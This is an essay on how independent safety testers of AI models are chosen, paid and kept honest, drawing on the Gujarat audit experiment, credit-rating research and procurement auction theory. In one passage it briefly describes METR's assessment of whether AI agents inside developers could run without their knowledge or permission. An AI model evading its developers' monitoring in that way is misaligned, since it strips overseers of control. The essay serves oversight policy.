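The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as running their own tests (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). It defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

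The definition forbids a tester from depending on a developer, which is not quite the same as being paid by one. A tester with twenty clients could presumably take a fee from one of them and still qualify, but a tester that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying. It's less clear whether relying on a developer's free computing makes a tester operationally dependent on that developer.

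One of the two exceptions covers a model that is at least as safe as an existing "reference" model whose risks are acceptable. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of relevant capabilities, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself, so it can use its own tests to decide that it doesn't need an outsider.

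According to the Future of Life Institute, the other exception applies when a developer cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. How hard a company has to look matters a great deal because there are so few evaluators. While the code was still in draft, the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, proposed exempting a developer only if a four-week search had found nobody suitable. It argued that a firm requirement would also give new testing organisations the confidence to enter the market.

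Under either exception, the developer still picks the tester whenever it needs one. The code's terms for their relationship are meant to protect the tester's judgement. Whether those terms are enough depends on how testers behave when clients can replace them, and the best evidence on that comes from factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Many of these plants hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution board. The board can fine or close a plant that breaks pollution limits.

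Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the scheme had strong protections on paper. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor that filed false readings. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000, or about $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

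Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random half of the plants, 233 in all, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
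- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small margin.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

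The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

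Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed that a plant had met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the auditors' particle readings under it were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the scheme and dishonest ones staying away.

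The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group, and most of the fall was in water pollution. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings that met the standard barely changed.

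That pattern fits how the board punished violations, which gave the heaviest polluters the most to fear from more accurate reports. The board ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over.

More frequent inspections alone may not achieve much. The researchers also roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in their shorter report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that several steps still lay between an inspection and any punishment.

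The full audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300 but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results could fade over a longer period if, for example, the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't settle this, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately.

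There is some evidence that accuracy pay itself helped. It began at the start of the second year, a year after the other changes, and reported pollution then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system but not elsewhere. Nothing else obvious changed at that moment, though something could have. The evidence for repeat checks is more tentative. Late in the experiment, audit firms whose readings the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too.

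The researchers think each part depended on the others. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the auditor has a reason to build a reputation for leniency. If someone else assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor will skip measurements. If the fee is high but nobody checks the auditor's work, a dishonest auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

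Suppose a false report brings a tester future business worth £100,000, and there is a 20% chance that a repeat check will expose it. The tester loses by lying only if exposure costs it more than £500,000, since a fifth of that is £100,000. A buyer can raise the penalty, check more often, or reduce the £100,000. Random assignment does the last of these, because a plant that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one with more work. Real testers also have consciences and reputations, but the same three quantities affect how much pressure they face.

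This suggests that the power to choose and dismiss the tester may matter more than who pays. A developer could pay for its own test without having much influence over it if someone else picked the tester and fixed the price. The Gujarat experiment didn't try that combination, so the idea rests on the researchers' reasoning rather than their measurements.

### The same worry about credit ratings

Gujarat's private auditors were small firms in a market widely seen as corrupt. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are much better known and have valuable reputations to lose. The borrower commonly pays for the rating.

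Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans and other debts. They compared the team that rated these investments, which also considered the agency's business interests, with a separate team that monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

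Neither study assigned agencies at random, so other differences could explain part of the results. Still, the studies weaken the argument that reputation alone keeps a paid assessor honest. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with few sellers, but think recent American history shows it is not enough without regulation.

In 2008 New York's attorney general tried a remedy that closely resembles OpenAI's rule on payment: an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. An agency that has already been paid has less reason to please the client on that job, though it may still want the client's next one.

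Leniency can also develop without anyone intending it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies research on auditing to AI, cites strong evidence that auditors who know a client well are more likely to judge in its favour, even though they also learn more about the business. Research also suggests that auditors are more likely to favour clients to whom they hope to sell other services. The paper concludes that, ideally, the audited company should neither choose nor pay its auditor.

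It also describes an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software, in which Pymetrics helped frame the questions. A developer that agrees on a test's scope privately with its tester can also shape the questions, and if it can narrow them, it may never need to soften the findings.

### What differs in AI testing

The Gujarat auditors were largely interchangeable because they measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, and 42 audit firms took part in the first year. AI testers are fewer and more specialised. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations devoted to AI testing probably employ only a few hundred full-time staff. An official who assigned testers at random could easily send a biology question to a group that studies deception. Each specialism may have only two or three qualified candidates, so a developer could often guess which one it would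 get.

A new tester also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in complex trades and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. But a long assignment gives the tester and the developer more time to grow friendly.

Repeat checks are hard for a different reason. In Gujarat, an engineer could visit the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas. A second AI tester would need access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced by then. Even with the right version, the two scores might differ because of elicitation rather than leniency. AI tests are easier to check in one respect, because a tester can save every exchange with the model for someone else to read. But several developers agree not to keep those exchanges, partly to protect the tester's private questions, so a checker would depend on the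 tester's records.

There is also no legal limit on how dangerous a model's answers may be, comparable to the limit on particles in smoke. A lenient auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number, whereas an AI tester can be lenient without stating anything false, by stopping the search for problems a little early or describing a worrying result in milder words. It would be difficult to design a contract that pays testers for accuracy in these respects, because the buyer often has no correct answer to compare with the report.

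The largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI testing is how testers get access. Gujarat's plants had to submit to an audit, and the board could close those that refused. AI developers mostly take part by choice, so even an unpaid tester such as METR has a reason to keep them happy.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR describing its early work with AI companies as informal pilots, in which companies supplied some access and computing credits but made no formal commitments. By early 2026, METR had much better terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them, and none had the right to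 approve the public report.

METR still made concessions. A company could leave the project without an announcement any time before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR told readers that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

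METR stands by its conclusions, and few testers have been as open about such pressures. It also takes no money from AI companies, so it can't have made the concessions to keep a paying client. Changing who pays for a test will not remove this kind of influence unless the tester also has a right of access.

### Who else could pay?

METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and it turns down gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. Its policy against company funding still allows free model use, which OpenAI counts as a form of compensation. Computing credits are less tempting than cash because a tester can't pay salaries with them, and a tester that had to buy all its own computing could run fewer tests.

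Donations can be substantial. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. That is about seven times the annual allocation of the US government's testing centre, although the donors may spread their money over several years. A developer can't threaten to withdraw this money. But other testers may struggle to raise as much, and donors can lose interest. Donors who worry about AI may also prefer testers who share their worries, which could create the opposite bias to developer funding.

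Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price until better arrangements become practical. It refuses payments that depend on the outcome, and it does not accept grants or investments from those organisations outside its contracts. Staff do not help evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest.

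There is a good practical case for letting the developer choose and pay its tester. The developer controls access to the model and can agree a contract quickly. A public competition can take months, which is too long for a test that has to finish before a release. Regular fees also let a tester hire specialists and keep them between jobs, which is difficult on one-off grants. A tester with several developers as clients can survive losing one. But there are few leading developers, so losing one matters more to an AI tester than losing a single plant did to an auditor in Gujarat.

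A public body, such as a regulator, could collect money, choose the testers and pay them, which comes closest to the Gujarat reform. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects private auditors appointed this way to have fewer conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of skills than the government has. It also expects the extra bureaucracy to cause delays, which could limit the supply of audits. Private auditors might get less access than officials would, and some would need security clearance. A regulator could avoid some of the delay by signing contracts before it knew which model it wanted to test.

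A less ambitious reform would let developers hire their own testers but require them to admit others too. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) suggests that a group of auditors not chosen by the developer get early access to each model. A developer would gain less from a favourable report if a second team might soon contradict it, though someone would still have to pay that team.

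**The whole industry could pay through a levy.** Every developer would contribute to a fund, and an industry body or an independent organisation would spend it. Brundage and colleagues think that in some cases even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of testing. If an industry body ran the fund, the companies under test would still have some collective say over who got the work, though no single company could easily punish its own tester.

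**Insurers and business customers.** An insurer that covers the harm caused by an AI system loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a strong reason to want an accurate test. It will only pay for one if it offers such cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' pending requests about excluding AI risks from their policies. An insurer's losses are also capped at the policy limit, so it would have less reason to investigate a disaster too large for anyone to insure against, which is the kind of harm many of these tests are for. Business customers in sensitive or regulated industries could also pay, but they may care more about whether a product works reliably than about whether a stranger could misuse it.

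Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models yet. They see a significant risk that auditors who compete for a company's business will become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. But there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they consider it unclear which would suit leading AI companies, so they ask for more research. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, which refuses company money, of Apollo Research, which charges for its work, and of the AI Underwriting Company. Such different interests might have made it hard to agree on a payment model even with better evidence.

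Their caution is reasonable up to a point, because the Gujarat experiment lasted two years and covered one kind of audit in one state. But waiting for proof before changing anything would favour current practice, which has no better evidence behind it. The research on auditors and rating agencies mostly counts against that practice.

Some changes don't depend on the payment model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that testers disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between testing organisations and AI companies. They would also standardise the terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a more favourable auditor. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would give them a reason not to be lenient.

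### Testers that work for both sides

Many testers already have both developers and regulators as clients. FAR.AI and SecureBio tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before release, and both now also work for the European Commission. METR relies on developers for access. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

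A government that hires a tester that also works for AI developers gets people who know how the latest models behave, and it may pay less because the tester has already built many of the tasks. Public contracts also make the tester less dependent on any one developer.

But the tester may have to assess one of its own clients. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* warns that even a publicly appointed auditor can have a conflict of interest if the audited company buys other services from it. If the Commission asked FAR.AI or SecureBio to examine an OpenAI model, the result could affect a company that either might want to work with again. The Commission could exclude any tester with recent ties to the developer, but because the field is small, this might rule out the people who understand the model best.

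Developers also worry that a tester will pass their secrets to a regulator or a rival. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved in a project know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This can stop information from spreading inside the organisation, but METR still depends on each of those developers for future access.

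Gujarat avoided some of this by separating the auditors from those who checked their work. The engineering colleges that repeated the measurements held a different class of licence from the private auditors and could not audit the plants in the experiment, so they could not win those plants as clients. AI testing has no similar division yet. The government institutes come closest because they have specialist staff and do not sell tests to developers, but Britain's and America's still depend on those developers for early access.

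## When do sealed bids reveal what a test will cost?

A tester usually knows more than the buyer about what the work will cost. A buyer that negotiates with only one tester has no other price to compare. Sealed bids make testers compete, which gives each a reason to ask for less. How close a bid comes to the tester's real cost depends on how many rivals the tester has and how the buyer sets the price.

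The easiest case to analyse is one in which all costs are private and one tester's cost gives no clue to another's. All the testers would do equally good work, so the lowest bid wins. In real purchases, testers also have to estimate some costs that they share, and buyers usually score quality. But even in the simple case, bids can fail to reveal costs when nobody makes a mistake.

### Bidding at cost and bidding above it

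In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey proposed awarding contracts to the lowest bidder, as usual, but paying it the second-lowest bid. Under this second-price rule, a tester can do no better than bid its cost.

Suppose a job would cost a tester £500,000. If the lowest rival bid is £650,000, the tester wins and receives £650,000 whether it bids £500,000 or £600,000. If it bids £700,000, it loses a job that would have earned it £150,000. If the lowest rival bid is £450,000, the tester can win only by bidding less than that, and it would then receive £450,000 for work that costs it £500,000. Its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its cost. This is true whatever the rivals bid, provided the bidders don't collude. Vickrey added that bidders would no longer need to spend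 time and money guessing what their rivals will do.

Under the more common first-price rule, the buyer pays the winner the amount it bid. A tester that bids its cost makes no profit even if it wins, so testers add a mark-up. A larger mark-up makes winning more profitable but less likely.

Suppose each tester's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between £400,000 and £1 million, and the tester with the £500,000 cost has one rival. If the rival bids as the theory predicts, a bid of £700,000 is certain to win and makes a profit of £200,000. A bid of £800,000 makes £300,000 if it wins, but it wins only two times in three, so its average profit is also £200,000. The best bid is £750,000, which wins five times in six and makes an average profit of about £208,000.

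More generally, let there be n testers with costs spread evenly between L and H. A tester with cost c should bid

b(c) = c + (H − c)/n

To see why, suppose all the rivals follow this rule and one tester considers bidding x. The chance that a particular rival bids higher is proportional to H − x. The tester wins only if all n − 1 rivals bid higher, so its expected profit, which is its profit if it wins times its chance of winning, is proportional to (x − c)(H − x)^(n−1). This is greatest when H − x = (n − 1)(x − c). Solving for x gives the formula, so the tester's best response is to follow the rule too. Vickrey derived the same result for buyers bidding for an object, who offer less than it is worth to them.

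The mark-up, (H − c)/n, shrinks as more testers bid. It is largest for the testers with the lowest costs, so first-price bids understate how much costs differ. With two testers, costs that range from £400,000 to £1 million produce bids from only £700,000 to £1 million.

| Number of testers bidding | Bid by the tester with a £500,000 cost | Its chance of winning | Average price the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
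| 2 | £750,000 | 83% | £800,000 |
| 5 | £600,000 | 48% | £600,000 |
| 18 | about £528,000 | 5% | about £463,000 |

The average price in the last row is lower than this tester's bid because, among eighteen testers, somebody else is nearly always cheaper.

Going from two bidders to five saves the buyer £200,000 on average, while the next thirteen bidders together save only £137,000 more. If each bid costs £10,000 to prepare, those thirteen extra bids cost the testers £130,000, which they have to recover. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) also lists bid preparation among the problems with second-price auctions and their relatives. When bidding costs money, a tester has to guess its chance of winning before deciding whether to bid, so it can no longer ignore its rivals.

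### Why the two rules cost the same on average

In the simple case, the buyer pays the same on average under the second-price rule as it would by paying the winner its own bid. The second-price rule pays the winner more than the least it would have accepted, but it also leads testers to bid lower, and the two effects cancel.

With two testers, the buyer pays the higher of the two costs under the second-price rule, which averages £800,000. The lower cost averages £600,000, and a tester with that cost bids £800,000 under the first-price rule. With n testers, the average price under either rule is L + 2(H − L)/(n + 1), which is £600,000 for five testers and about £463,000 for eighteen.

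The two rules produce the same average payment because a first-price bidder in effect bids the likely cost of its nearest rival. If the tester with the £500,000 cost wins against one rival, the rival's cost must lie between £500,000 and £1 million, a range that averages £750,000. The tester bids this amount under the first-price rule and would receive it on average if it won under the second-price rule.

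Myerson (1981) proved a much more general version, the revenue equivalence theorem, in *Optimal Auction Design*. In procurement terms, the buyer's expected payment depends only on who wins for each possible set of costs and on how much profit a tester with the highest possible cost can expect. Both rules give the job to the cheapest tester and leave a tester with the highest possible cost no profit, so the buyer's expected payment is the same under both. The result requires independent costs and testers that care only about average profit, not about risk. For a first-price auction to pick the cheapest tester every time, the testers' costs must also follow the same probability distribution.

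The average price is the same under both rules, but the second-price rule exposes the buyer to more risk. Vickrey calculated that, with n testers, the variance of the price is 2n/(n − 1) times as large under the second-price rule as under the first-price rule. With two testers in this example, the standard deviation is about £141,000 under the second-price rule and £71,000 under the first-price rule. A government department with a fixed annual budget might reasonably prefer the first-price rule for this reason alone.

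These assumptions are hard to meet. A small nonprofit that needs the next contract to pay its staff may cut its first-price mark-up to improve its chances, which makes the first-price rule cheaper for the buyer. It has no such reason to change a second-price bid. Differences between testers can make the first-price rule either cheaper or more expensive. In one of Vickrey's examples, applied here to testing, everybody knows one tester's cost but knows only that its sole rival's is between £400,000 and £1 million. The first-price rule is then cheaper for the buyer if the known cost is below about £740,000 and more expensive if it is above. The tester with the higher cost also sometimes wins under the first-price rule, because the other has added too large a mark-up.

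*Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the research behind that year's economics prize, reports that revenue equivalence failed in laboratory experiments in the early 1980s, even when the experimenters controlled the bidders' values. An early study of US timber auctions found higher revenue from sealed bids, but its evidence was weak, and later researchers found no significant differences between formats. The academy considers independent private values rare in practice. The formula is therefore a better guide to how mark-ups change with competition than to any particular price.

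### Setting a maximum price

A *reserve price* in procurement is the most the buyer will pay. It matters most when there are few bidders. With a single bidder, the formula gives a bid of H regardless of the tester's cost, so only the reserve limits the price.

Suppose two testers are bidding and the buyer sets a reserve of £700,000. Under the first-price rule, the tester with the £500,000 cost now bids £660,000 instead of £750,000, because it has less to gain from bidding high. When the buyer awards the contract, it pays about £667,000 on average, down from £800,000. But there is a one in four chance that both testers' costs are above £700,000, in which case the buyer gets no test.

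Whether the reserve is worthwhile depends on how much the buyer values the test. If the buyer values it at £1 million, the reserve raises the buyer's average gain from £200,000 to £250,000. Above £1.2 million, the risk of getting no test outweighs the saving. A buyer that wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon probably values the answer at far more than the testers' fees, so it should be wary of a tight reserve. With five testers, the same reserve lowers the average price only from £600,000 to about £584,000, and the chance of no award is only about 3%.

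The testers also have to believe that the buyer will keep to the limit. If they expect the buyer to raise it when nobody bids, they have no reason to lower their bids.

A buyer can also abuse a reserve if it tells each tester the figure privately. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) analyses the equivalent problem for a seller who contacts buyers one by one. In procurement, a company might get an offer of £650,000 from one tester, then tell the next that it cannot pay more than £600,000. If the second tester agrees, the company saves money. If not, it still has the first offer, and neither tester can tell that the company broke its own rules. Testers that expect this will bid higher from the start, so the company can end up paying more. The paper shows that announcing the reserve publicly solves this problem, although the buyer could still make a private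 deal with one bidder before the announcement. A government can easily publish its reserve in the tender notice, but AI companies that approach testers privately have no obvious place to announce one.

### Why second-price contracts are rare

Buyers hardly ever use second-price bidding, even though it can reveal costs without being more expensive on average. *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) gives two important explanations: bidders fear that the buyer will cheat, and they have reasons not to reveal their true costs.

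The buyer can easily cheat in a second-price auction. If it receives bids of £500,000 and £800,000, it should pay the winner £800,000, but it could claim that the runner-up bid £520,000. The winner can't disprove this without seeing the other bid. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) repeats a story from *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000), which came from an auctioneer in Connecticut. An elderly customer sent in high bids by post, trusting the auctioneer to charge him only the second-highest bid, but the auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot.

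Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed to get the best price can have at most two of three properties: sealed bids, a reason for every bidder to be truthful, and no reason for the auctioneer to cheat. Their proof assumes independent private values and that only the winner pays or receives money. First-price bidding gives up truthfulness, but each winner can check that it received what it asked for. (Banchio and colleagues' objection arises only when bidders don't know the reserve in advance.)

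Vickrey foresaw that a buyer might invent the runner-up's bid, and suggested giving the bids to a trusted third party and showing the winner the runner-up's bid. A government could do both, and would probably find it harder to invent a bid than a private company would, because auditors can inspect its files. Neither safeguard would prevent an official and the winner from bribing the runner-up to withdraw, which would raise the price to the third bid. Reputation offers some protection. But in one of the models in Rothkopf and Harstad (1995), *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions*, a trusted buyer that cheats whenever cheating is profitable eventually destroys that trust. In the other model, an honest buyer would not choose the second-price format.

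Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn put more weight on bidders' reluctance to bid truthfully. A tester that bids its true cost of £500,000 under the second-price rule reveals that cost to the buyer. The buyer may pay £800,000 this time, but when it negotiates a follow-up next year, it will know that the tester could accept far less. Because the market has so few buyers, a leak of the bid to an AI company could affect much of the tester's future income. The tester therefore has a reason to inflate its bid, and the format then loses its main advantage, which is that bids reveal costs.

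An open auction, in which the price falls until only one tester is willing to continue, partly avoids this. The winner reveals only that it would work for less than the price at which its last rival dropped out. Akbarpour and Li show that the equivalent auction for sellers gives bidders a reason to be truthful and the auctioneer a reason to follow the rules, even if the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that people in experiments find the best strategy more easily in an open auction than in a sealed second-price one. However, open auctions are slower than sealed ones, and awkward when bidders offer different methods as well as different prices.

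### Collusion and joint bids

All these calculations assume that testers bid against one another. Suppose two testers, with costs of £500,000 and £600,000, secretly agree that the cheaper one will win, and the buyer's maximum is £1 million. Under the second-price rule, the cheaper tester bids £500,000, the other bids £1 million, and the buyer pays £1 million. The other tester would lose money by breaking the pact, because it could win only by bidding below £500,000 for work that costs it £600,000. Under the first-price rule, the cheaper tester has to bid close to £1 million to profit from the pact. The other tester could then win with a bid of £950,000 and make a profit of £350,000, so betrayal is more tempting under this rule, although collusion is still possible.

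No public evidence suggests that AI testers have rigged bids. But there are few of them, they often know each other, and they have legitimate reasons to discuss joint work. Perhaps none of the six organisations sharing the European Commission's chemical and biological lot could have done the whole job alone. Partners in a joint bid usually have to discuss costs to divide the work, and they may use what they learn when they later compete against each other. A winning bidder could also reward a rival for not bidding by giving it a subcontract.

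Joint bids can raise prices even when everyone is honest. Suppose six testers could each do a job alone, with costs in the same range as before. If they bid separately, the buyer pays about £571,000 on average. If they form two teams of three, and each team gives the work to its cheapest member, the average rises to about £614,000. The same tester does the work in both cases, but the price rises because it no longer competes with its partners. The extra £43,000 could be worth paying if cooperation makes the work cheaper or better. A buyer can ask each team why its members could not bid alone, and a reserve price limits how much the buyer overpays if the answer is untrue.

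Publishing the results may help a cartel. Akbarpour and Li mention the argument that keeping the winner's name secret makes it easier for cartel members to cheat on one another. Governments that routinely publish award notices cannot keep the name secret, but the notices also help outsiders spot suspicious patterns.

### Giving the work to more than one tester

A buyer that always hires the cheapest tester may drive the others out of the market. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) studies this problem for blockchain networks that buy computing work, but much of its reasoning applies to safety tests. A sole supplier can raise its prices later, has less reason to become more efficient, and leaves the buyer with no alternative if it fails. Different suppliers may also have skills the buyer will need in future. The paper cites a study which found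 that, without money set aside for small firms, their participation in procurement auctions would fall by 40% and weaker competition would raise the buyer's costs.

They propose dividing the work according to the bids. Each supplier's share is proportional to 1/bᵅ, where b is its bid and α is a number the buyer chooses. If α is close to zero, everyone gets nearly the same share. If α is very large, the lowest bidder gets almost everything. If two testers would charge £500,000 and £600,000 for the whole job, an α of 4 gives the cheaper one about 67% of the work. If their costs are proportional to their shares, the work costs them about £532,000, only £32,000 more than if the cheaper tester did it all.

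The buyer's bill can rise by much more than that. Garimidi and colleagues work out payments that make honest bidding the best strategy for every supplier. With no limit on bids, these come to about £819,000 in this example, compared with £600,000 in an ordinary second-price auction. An expensive supplier that still gets a share of the work risks less by bidding high, so the buyer has to pay more to keep bids honest. A maximum bid reduces the payments but may concentrate the work among fewer suppliers.

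Paying each supplier its bid for its share instead is easier to understand, but suppliers add mark-ups again. When Garimidi and colleagues modelled 16 suppliers, none more than twice as expensive as the cheapest, the cost of doing the work was at most 40% above the minimum with an α of 4. Under either payment method, a supplier can also gain by posing as several bidders. This is a serious problem on an anonymous network, but a government can check who owns each company.

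Safety tests are harder to split than computing work. Two testers that share a job may each have to learn the model, build software and clear security checks, so each tester's costs do not fall in proportion to its share of the work. Splitting a test makes most sense when its parts need different skills, or when the buyer wants two independent answers to the same question.

A buyer can also hire testers in stages. *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (Farhadi, Chli and Jennings, 2021) presents an auction for a computing task with a strict deadline. The buyer starts with cheaper suppliers and adds others if the chance of finishing on time falls below a threshold that changes as the deadline approaches. In simulations, the auction performed 59% better than the best existing method. But the buyer in that auction knows when the task is finished,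 whereas a safety tester can deliver a report on time and still miss the danger. Staged hiring would therefore suit test work with a visible end point, such as writing a set number of tasks or repeating a known attack, better than an open-ended search for weaknesses.

### Working back from a published price

If the simple model were true, an outsider could work out the winner's cost from a first-price award. Rearranging the formula gives c = (nb − H)/(n − 1). A winning bid of £750,000 would imply a cost of £500,000 with two bidders and about £735,000 with eighteen.

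With few bidders, the estimate depends heavily on H, the highest cost any tester might have, which the outsider has to guess. If H is £1.2 million instead of £1 million, the estimate for two bidders drops from £500,000 to £300,000, while the estimate for eighteen drops only to about £724,000. With one bidder, the formula gives no estimate. Under the second-price rule, the award price is the runner-up's cost, so the outsider learns only that the winner's cost was no higher.

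Economists estimate hidden values from real bids, usually by assuming that auction theory is correct and working backwards. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites researchers who did this with prices from French aubergine auctions. But aubergines sell in large numbers under the same rules, whereas AI safety tests are few and differ from one another, and outsiders rarely see the losing bids. Where quality counts for most of the score, as in Britain's cyber and autonomy contract, the theory's formula would not apply even if the bids were public.

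The award price is usually an upper limit on what a commercial firm expected to spend. But a nonprofit may use donations to cover part of the work, and any tester may accept a loss to win a prestigious client or build tests that it can use again. The buyer can estimate the cost better than someone who sees only the award price, because it can compare all the bids and ask for a breakdown of staff time and computing. If it published the losing bids without names, other buyers would have a much better idea of what tests cost, though in such a small market the testers could probably guess who had bid what.

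## Why can the winning bid be lower than the true cost?

The bidding formula for private costs assumes that each tester knows its own costs for the job. In AI safety testing, much of the cost becomes clear only after work begins, so testers have to base their bids on estimates. The lowest bidder is often the one that most underestimated the cost. Some testers also have reasons to bid below their own estimates.

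### What a tester can't know before it starts

Computing is the easiest part of the cost to measure. According to OpenAI, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) improved results in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests by up to 59%. A tester that had priced the job at 10 million tokens per attempt would have needed up to ten times as much computing to see that improvement, and still wouldn't have found the most the model could do.

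Longer tasks need more computing. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. The institute also estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million, succeeding four times out of five.

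McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually reached higher scores when they had large computing budgets. A tester that prices a job from its experience with last year's model will therefore tend to underestimate the cost. Extra computing doesn't help on every benchmark, however. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model the institute tested stopped improving within the usual computing budget.

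A single test run costs little, but the total grows with the number of tasks, repeats and models. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 hacking tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 runs per model, which would cost about $3,600 at the average price and up to $21,000 at the highest. Success rates in AISI's tests also rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so five more increases of that size would take 32 times as many tokens.

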